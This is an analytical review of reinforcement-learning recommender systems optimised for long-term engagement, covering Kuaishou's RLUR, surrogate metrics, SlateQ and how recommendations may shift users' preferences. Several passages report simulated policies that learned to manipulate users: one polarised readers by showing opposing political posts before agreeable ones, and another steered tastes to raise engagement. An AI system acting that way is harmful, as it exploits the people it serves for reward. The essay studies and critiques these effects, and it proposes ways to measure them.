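RLUR is the clearest case of a company training a policy for retention and then measuring it. Kuaishou's app predicts eight responses to each video, such as watch time, likes and follows. At each request, the policy picks a weight between 0 and 4 for each prediction, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. When the user leaves, the clock starts, and it stops when the user next opens the app. The policy learns to minimise

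T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the gaps after successive sessions and γ is 0.95. The discount applies only between sessions. If it also applied to every request, a return time that followed 50 requests would count for only about 8% of its value in the first one, and the policy would barely learn from it.

Return times are difficult to use as a reward because they depend on events outside the app, so RLUR divides each one by a prediction of how long the user would normally stay away. It also trains separate policies for more and less active users, because very active users would otherwise dominate the training. Since the reward arrives hours or days late, RLUR also rewards immediate engagement, which tends to go with early returns, so it does not optimize for retention alone.

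Kuaishou randomly split its users between RLUR and CEM, a standard method that searches for good ranking weights by trial and error. After about 100 days, RLUR's users opened the app 0.45% more often than CEM's. Daily users were up 0.2%, next-day retention 0.053%, and seventh-day retention 0.063%. These gains are small, but Cai and colleagues say that increases of 0.1% in daily users and 0.01% in retention are statistically significant on platforms of this size. They did not publish confidence intervals for the results.

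The gains grew slowly until day 80 and then sharply until day 100. RLUR was still learning during the test, so this growth could reflect improvements in the policy, a long-term effect on users, or both. A group that got a frozen copy of the policy would have helped to separate these causes. Cai and colleagues don't explain the sudden rise.

RLUR also provides something missing from the work at Taobao and DiDi, a simulated and a live gain for the same pair of methods. The team built a simulator from a public set of Kuaishou records, with one component that predicts when users leave and another that predicts on which of the next ten days they return. In the simulator, next-day retention was 0.587 under CEM and 0.618 under RLUR, a gain of 5.3%. The live gain was 0.053%, so the effect ratio is about 100. (If the live figure is in percentage points, the ratio is nearly 60.)

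The simulator correctly predicted which policy would win, but its estimate of the margin was useless. The simulated and live tests differed in more than their users, because the team trained RLUR separately for each and the public records may not represent the whole app. Still, the poor estimate suggests that retention is even harder to simulate accurately than clicks. Whether people open an app tomorrow depends mostly on their lives outside it, and a simulator can easily overstate the effect of the videos.

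### Do early signs predict later visits?

Most companies can't wait 100 days for each experiment, so they rely on surrogates, which are early measurements that stand in for a later outcome. The simplest surrogate is an early measurement of the same metric. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach at Netflix, using the first 14 days of a metric to forecast its average over 63 days for 1,098 versions of the service's personalisation algorithms. Decisions based on the forecast agreed with decisions based on the full 63 days about 95% of the time.

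The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most versions make no significant difference. For every 100 versions that won at 63 days, the forecast picked 65, along with about 17 that had not won. These rates fit 95% agreement only if about one version in ten won, so a rule that launched nothing would have agreed about 90% of the time. The forecast also had an advantage because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average.

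More reassuringly, the forecast never recommended a version that turned out to be significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix could make up for the improvements the forecast missed by running about 53% more tests, since each would take two weeks instead of nine. That is a good argument for ordinary improvements whose effects settle within two months, but the extra tests wouldn't help detect changes that take a year.

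Wang and colleagues looked for less direct signs of long-term effects by testing whether users' early behaviour predicts how often they visit later. They followed 2 million infrequent users of a Google recommendation platform for five months, during which only 2.3% became frequent visitors. They then used a model to predict which ones from their behaviour in the first four weeks. Given one user who became frequent and one who didn't, the model ranked them correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the team compared only users who had consumed similar numbers of items, the model was right 57% to 63% of the time. Early behaviour therefore predicts later visits only weakly.

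The two most useful signs were the variety of topics a user watched and how soon the user returned to the homepage. The team added each to the reward of a reinforcement-learning recommender. For variety, it multiplied the usual reward by e^(5Δ), where Δ is the change in the entropy of the user's recent topics. If someone has watched 99 videos on one topic, watching one on another raises the entropy from 0 to 0.056 and the reward for that video by about 32%. For homepage visits, it multiplied the reward by 11 if the user soon came back and watched something properly.

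Both versions increased visiting in live tests. The gain from the variety reward grew during its test, while the homepage reward mainly affected infrequent users. This is good evidence that the signs were useful, because users were assigned to groups at random. But for the variety reward, the team measured a proxy for long-term visiting frequency instead of following users for another five months. Part of the homepage reward's result is also expected, since a policy rewarded for homepage visits should produce more of them.

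A behavior that predicts later visits may not cause them. People with more free time watch a wider range of videos and also visit more often, so showing someone a wider range may not make them visit more. Pandora checked such inferences against a 21-month experiment on ads. Several statistical methods that used only observational data gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and some got its sign wrong.

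Optimising a surrogate also makes it less reliable. Suppose past tests show that people who are active seven days after a change are usually active after 60. If a team then sent everyone a notification on day seven, activity that day would rise, but its relationship with activity on day 60 would no longer hold. This is much like simulator exploitation, because a surrogate in a reward is a very simple model of how users will behave later, and training searches for ways to raise the predicted value. Agreement with past tests doesn't rule this out, for the same reason that it can't show that a simulated user is reliable.

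Some newer methods therefore allow for error in surrogates. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) uses early outcomes as imperfect indicators of a delayed reward, whereas some earlier methods assumed that they captured it fully. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) applies related ideas to podcasts on a large streaming service and reports substantial gains over methods that optimize for short-term outcomes. Participants in the 2026 workshop concluded that a simple early version of the target metric is often hard to beat, and that a company needs at least a few long experiments to check any surrogate.

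### Effects that build up through the catalogue

Long-term effects can come from changes in the catalogue as well as changes in users. If a policy recommends new videos, some become popular, and everyone later has a better selection. An ordinary A/B test can't measure this improvement because both groups choose from the same catalogue, so videos that one group helps to discover are soon available to the other.

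Su and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the videos as well as the users. On a Google short-video platform, each of two groups of users got recommendations from its own set of videos, with the number of videos in proportion to the number of users. For one group, the policy reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Over three months, about 50% more videos became successful in that group's set than in the other. The result was similar for success thresholds from 10,000 to 10 million positive interactions, counting only interactions after the videos had lost their reserved places.

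To test whether a larger catalogue matters to users, the team hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users, as predicted by a model based on surveys, fell significantly, and the loss grew over time. This is only indirect evidence for exploration, because hiding random videos is not the same as never having discovered new ones. In a separate six-week test, a policy that favored videos whose appeal was uncertain steadily increased the number of satisfied daily users. That test split users but not videos, so the gain probably came from fresher videos and new interests, and the test would miss most of the benefit of a larger catalogue.

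In the Taobao, YouTube and Spotify simulations, the policy could not change the catalogue, so this kind of exploration would have lowered its reward with no later benefit.

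## Whether changes in users' preferences were measured

The live tests of simulator-trained policies at Taobao, DiDi and Spotify reported purchases, orders and completed tracks, but none reported what users wanted before and after. Post-periods can show that a policy's effect on behaviour outlasts the policy, but finding out whether users' preferences changed takes a separate measurement. The studies that examined preferences under far-sighted policies were simulations, so the researchers had to decide beforehand how a recommendation changes a person's preferences.

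### What counts as a preference shift

Recommendations cause a preference shift when they change what people want. A researcher could test for this by offering people the same choice before and after several months of recommendations, with the same options and descriptions and in similar circumstances. If people randomly assigned to one policy change their choices more than people assigned to another, the policies have affected their preferences differently.

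Records of clicks or listening can give the same impression for other reasons:

- **Exposure:** a music service plays more jazz, so people listen to more jazz.
- **Beliefs about the catalogue:** a jazz fan who never sees any jazz concludes that the service has none and stops searching for it.
- **Habit:** someone starts the same playlist every morning without thinking, but would pick something else if asked.
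- **Boredom:** someone skips a song they have heard too often and enjoys it again after a month's break.

Suppose a viewer clicks on 10% of the documentaries and 10% of the comedies they are shown. The old policy shows 20 documentaries and 80 comedies a week, so the viewer clicks on 2 documentaries and 8 comedies. A new policy shows 60 documentaries and 40 comedies, so the viewer clicks on 6 and 4. Documentaries rise from 20% to 60% of the viewer's clicks, but the viewer likes them as much as before.

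Dividing clicks by the number of items shown would correct the mistake here, but it wouldn't work in every case. If the new policy also picks better documentaries, the viewer will click on a larger share of them even if they like documentaries in general no more than before.

A recommender that treats clicks as evidence of taste can then amplify the change. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021) gives the example of a user who is curious about objectionable videos. If the system keeps showing them, it will probably get positive feedback, and over time it may show mainly such videos, even if the user's curiosity is no stronger than before.

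### How SlateQ's simulated viewers changed their interests

The simulated viewers that Google built for SlateQ had interests that changed as they watched. Each viewer's interest in a topic is a number I between −1 and 1. When the viewer watches a video on that topic, the interest moves by

size of change = y × (1 − |I|) × |I|

where y is 0.3. The interest rises with probability (1 + I) / 2 and falls otherwise. For an interest of 0.5, the size of the change is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075. The interest therefore rises to 0.575 with probability 0.75 and falls to 0.425 with probability 0.25, for an average gain of 0.0375. An interest of −0.5 is just as likely to become more negative, so showing people a topic they dislike usually makes them dislike it more.

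This is the rule as Ie and colleagues describe it, but their printed formula has −I in place of the final |I|. With an interest of 0.5, it gives a change of −0.075, which the viewer would add to their interest with probability 0.75, so a liking that should usually grow would usually shrink. The formula works as described for negative interests. The minus sign is probably a slip, since the paper calls the result the "absolute" change. Taken literally, the formula would make interest in every topic fall on average, and a policy could gain nothing by cultivating an interest.

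Even with the sign corrected, the rule differs from the paper's description of it. Ie and colleagues say that entrenched interests change less than neutral ones, but under the rule an interest of exactly 0 never changes. The largest possible change is the 0.075 in the example. At an interest of 0.1, the average gain per video is only 0.0027. A policy can therefore strengthen an existing liking but can hardly create one. Ie and colleagues call the rule stylised and did not fit it to data about real viewers.

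A policy that maximises return can gain from this rule because better videos use up less of the viewer's 200 units of time. Suppose a viewer watches videos on two topics, one with quality 1 and the other with quality −1, which use about 2.9 and 5.1 units per video. If 20% of the viewer's choices are from the better topic, the 200 units last about 43 videos. If the policy strengthens the viewer's interest in that topic until it accounts for half of their choices, they last 50 videos, or 16% more.

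Ie and colleagues intended the policy to face this choice between steering viewers towards better topics and using up their time in the meantime. They let the policy see every viewer's interests so that they could focus on how it learned to influence them. A topic's "quality" affects these viewers only by making the session last longer, so a topic that people watched compulsively and regretted would count as high quality. The word makes the steering sound more harmless than it is.

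The average quality of the videos watched rose from −0.54 under the myopic policy to −0.31 under the best far-sighted one. The far-sighted policy may have picked better videos for viewers whose interests stayed the same, or it may have changed their interests. Ie and colleagues don't report how much the interests changed. Repeating the experiment with y set to 0, which would keep every interest fixed, would have shown how much of the gain came from changing them. Their live test on YouTube measured only engagement.

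### Simulated policies that learned to change preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how far simulated users' preferences moved. Their simulation represents each user's taste and each item's content as an angle on a circle. Engagement is highest when the two angles match and negative when they are opposite. A group of 1,000 users starts with tastes around 130°, and each user gets ten feeds in a row.

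The rule for how tastes change comes from a theory by the economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their own preferences. Simulated users expect the most common items in their current feed to take up even more of the next one. If 60% of a feed is sport and 40% is music, they expect about 77% of the next one to be sport. They then lean towards tastes that would let them enjoy what they expect to see, though they still give 90% of the weight to their present tastes. Because their preferences change with their beliefs about the catalogue, a real experiment would have to measure both preferences and beliefs.

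Carroll and colleagues also gave the policy an incentive to shift users' preferences. Users with tastes near 270° choose much less randomly than those near 80°, so they bring more engagement. If a feed is split equally between content that matches the user's taste exactly and content at a right angle to it, a user at 270° picks the matching content 98% of the time, compared with 73% for a user at 80°. The table gives total engagement over the ten feeds, and the value of the same choices judged by the preferences users started with and by those they would have developed with random feeds.

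| Policy | Engagement | Judged by starting preferences | Judged by preferences under random feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted policy got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, mainly by moving users' tastes to one region of the circle. Judged by their original tastes, their eventual choices had no value. With random feeds, most users would have drifted the other way. The myopic policy moved users towards the same region, but less strongly.

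The penalised policy's reward gave equal weight to all three columns. The policy kept users close to their original tastes, but its engagement was 30% below the unpenalised policy's and 8% below the myopic one's. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though YouTube launches new systems for gains of less than 1%. Such a penalty would also discourage changes that people would welcome, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody wants a recommender that tries to keep tastes fixed.

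A company can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from records of feeds and choices. They then used the model as a user simulator to train policies and predict the shifts those policies would cause. For the unpenalised far-sighted policy, the model predicted a combined score of 7.17 on the three measures, but the true score was 3.36. For the penalised policy, the prediction was 15.15 and the true score 15.52. The model ranked the policies correctly but greatly overestimated the score of the one that changed people most, even though it was given the rule by which users chose items. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to warn of such policies.

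*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a feed of political posts. The policy makes 30 recommendations per user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever the policy shows this user a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping the chance at 75%. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users.

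Provoking people could get more clicks. Suppose each right-wing post multiplies the chance of a click on left-wing posts by 1.1, an invented factor. Showing only left-wing posts gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Showing seven right-wing posts first gets only 0.7 clicks from those posts but raises the chance of a click on left-wing posts to the 75% limit. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

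The policy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation learned to polarise users. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on, mostly showed the opposing side in the second quarter, and then showed posts the user agreed with. It used the same strategy on left-wing and right-wing users, with the sides reversed, but not on centrists, since it couldn't polarise them. It also used the strategy on users whose starting opinions did not appear in training.

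Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between a system that could profit from changing users and one whose policy actually does. They say a policy "exploits" user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition is useful for simulations because researchers can switch the effect off and train again. Setting y to 0 in SlateQ's simulation would be one such test.

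Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed the effect, based on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, and they say their version is greatly simplified. They also represent an opinion as a probability of clicking, so the simulation can't distinguish users who have become more left-wing from users who are just angrier and click more.

A simple comparison policy earned similar rewards to the trained one by picking sources at random for ten posts and then sticking with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the manipulative policy when a safer one earned nearly as much. But ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, so the simple policy also polarised users by accident. A comparison with a policy that never showed opposing posts would better measure how much reward the manipulation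 added.

### Would a deployed recommender learn the same thing?

These simulations show that a learning algorithm can find a way to profit from changing preferences when one exists. For a deployed policy to do so, four things have to be true:

1. Recommendations change what people want by enough to matter.
2. People with certain preferences bring in more reward.
3. The reward looks far enough ahead to include that gain.
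4. The training data reveal that recommendations caused it.

The general claim that recommendations can affect people is well supported. Carroll and colleagues cite experiments in which online content changed moods, beliefs and preferences, but they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Friends, family and work also shape people's tastes, so the effect of one feed could be small, though a service with a billion users could profit from even a tiny effect.

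Some preferences may also be more valuable to a service than others. It may have more videos for certain tastes, and people with strong interests may watch more than people with mild ones. But steering people towards those preferences can backfire if they get tired of the result and leave, which a far-sighted policy would count as a loss. Users might also welcome the change, for example if it leads them to better-made videos.

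Few of these policies would have been rewarded much for changing someone's tastes over several weeks, because they learned from short periods of activity. SlateQ's live policy learned from several days of visits, and YouTube's REINFORCE recommender from 4 to 10 hours of activity. If a policy discounts rewards by 10% a day, a gain that arrives after a month counts for only about 4% of its value. The concern is greater for newer systems, such as Kuaishou's retention policy, which aim to increase visits over a longer period.

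A single recommendation has very little effect on anyone's tastes, and even in RecSim, ordinary reinforcement learning had trouble detecting slow changes in satisfaction through the noise. Policies trained in simulators are even more limited, because they can learn only about changes that the simulator contains. Virtual Taobao's simulated customers disappear after one search, and Spotify's simulated listeners ignore track order and have fixed tastes, so neither policy could learn to benefit from changing anyone's preferences. DiDi's simulated drivers carry their recent activity from one day to the next, so a policy could learn to get them into the habit of working more, but this would not show whether they wanted to.

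I think the argument is useful for identifying which systems deserve a check, but the evidence that these policies learned to change preferences is poor. Ruling out manipulation wouldn't rule out preference shifts, because a policy can change users' preferences without any incentive to do so, as the myopic one did in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses a similar case, in which the recommender treats users' tastes as fixed while gradually shifting those tastes towards what it recommends.

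### YouTube and the "different state"

The best-known claim that a far-sighted recommender changed real people comes from Kevin Roose's New York Times article *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019). Roose tells the story of Caleb Cain, a college dropout drawn into far-right politics on YouTube, and describes the REINFORCE recommender as "a kind of long-term addiction machine". He quotes a talk in which Minmin Chen, a Google researcher who led the work on it, said the system could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar content.

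In reinforcement learning, a user's "state" includes what they have watched, so a person who watches one video on an unfamiliar topic is in a different state by definition. This statement therefore does not necessarily mean that YouTube was changing what people wanted, though it sounds like an admission of that. Chen may have meant that people's interests grew, or only that they saw and watched a wider range of videos. According to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube’s ‘rabbit hole’ recommendation algorithm* (2019), Roose found the talk on video and asked experts to help translate its technical language. A word like "state" could easily take on its everyday meaning in that process.

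The measured result in Roose's article is an increase of nearly 1% in views across the site, a gain in engagement that could occur without any change in users' preferences. A YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company used reinforcement learning but said it was meant to make recommendations more accurate by reducing a bias towards popular videos. This agrees with the published account of the system, in which correcting for the old policy's favorites led to more recommendations from the rest of the catalogue.

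The dates also make REINFORCE an unlikely cause of Cain's radicalisation. The New York Times reported that his transformation was complete by November 2016, and that in 2018 he began to see the left-wing videos that changed his mind again. In a February 2019 talk, Chen called the system YouTube's most successful launch in two years, so it almost certainly launched after 2016. An earlier YouTube algorithm may still have influenced Cain, but his viewing history alone isn't enough to separate its influence from that of his own searches and circumstances.

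Larger studies have the same difficulty. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, from the Computational Social Science Lab, summarises research by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues, who followed the browsing of more than 300,000 YouTube users. They concluded that the recommender may not radicalise users in the way earlier work had suggested, and that YouTube is one part of a larger system through which people find political content. This is good evidence against the simplest version of Roose's story, because it covers a representative panel instead of one man. But the researchers recorded what people watched and didn't randomly assign them to different recommenders.

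### When later listening stands in for taste

YouTube Music's simulated newcomers depend on the assumption that when people signed up, they already liked the artists they listened to most in the following weeks. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* calls these artists the user's "true" interests and reports that newcomers were more likely to have selected similar artists.

Suppose a newcomer likes two artists equally, but the sign-up page shows only one of them. The newcomer selects that artist, and the service recommends the artist's songs. A month later, the records contain 20 hours of listening to this artist and 2 hours to the other. A user model trained on these records learns that similar newcomers strongly prefer the artist on the sign-up page. In simulation, a new policy that shows the other artist would get too few selections, even though real newcomers would have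 been just as happy with it. The simulator would be biased towards the choices of the policy that produced its data.

The team concedes in a footnote that early recommendations reflect the sign-up choices and affect later listening. It argues that this effect shrinks over time because people also search for music and the recommender explores. That would be true if most listening came from searches, but a recommender that learns from listening can also preserve an early advantage, as in the example of the curious viewer. Selections would correlate with later listening whether people selected artists they already loved or came to love the artists they had selected, so the correlation doesn't show whether the effect shrinks.

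The assumption also makes preference shifts impossible to detect. If someone discovers an artist through a recommendation and becomes a fan, the model treats them as having always liked the artist. The team could check how much this matters by inferring favorites only from music that people searched for, then running the same policies again. If the simulated results changed, the model had learned partly from the old recommender's choices. Searches are still an imperfect measure of original taste, because people also search for artists they discovered through recommendations.

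### A live test of preference shift

A company could measure preference shifts by adding a few steps to an ordinary A/B test.

A study of preference change would start by surveying a large sample of users outside the feed. The survey could ask them to choose between pairs of items, described briefly and without saying whether the service has them. Everyone should see the same list, which should include topics that neither policy favors. To give people a reason to answer honestly, the company could give some of them an item they chose. Separate questions would cover what people think the catalogue contains and which topics they are tired of.

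The company would then randomly assign these users to the old or new policy for several months. It could also give a small third group random recommendations, which Carroll and colleagues use as the baseline for how preferences would change without a recommender's influence. That group would have a worse experience, and the baseline would still be approximate because random recommendations influence preferences too.

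For a neutral period of perhaps a month after that, everyone would get the same recommendations, chosen without using anyone's history. This would give boredom time to fade and habits time to weaken. Hohnhold and colleagues used a similar post-period for search ads, but here the feeds would be identical, so differences in people's histories couldn't affect what they saw.

The company would repeat the survey at the end of this period and again three months later. To avoid survivorship bias, it would have to contact everyone it had originally assigned, including people who had stopped using the service.

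The sample size is manageable. If answers about a topic have a standard deviation of 1 and the company wants to detect a shift of 0.05, the formula 16σ²/δ² from Larsen and colleagues gives 6,400 people per group. Adjusting for each person's answers in the first survey would reduce this to about 3,300 if the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.7. Even if only one person in ten completed both surveys, the company would need to invite about 33,000 per group, a small number for YouTube or Spotify. Detecting a shift of 0.01 would take 25 times as many people.

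Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that experimenting on real users to study manipulation raises ethical questions. This is a good reason not to deploy a policy designed to manipulate people, but a weaker objection to surveying users in a test the company would run anyway. Without the survey, the company would expose them to the same policy and not learn how it affected them.

If the company trained the policy in a simulator where users' interests change, it could also publish the predicted shift in those interests before the test began. That would give an effect ratio for preferences alongside those for clicks and retention.

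The first survey should also include questions about which interests people want to develop and which they want to lose. Someone who wanted to learn more history would welcome a growing taste for documentaries, but someone trying to spend less time on YouTube would not.
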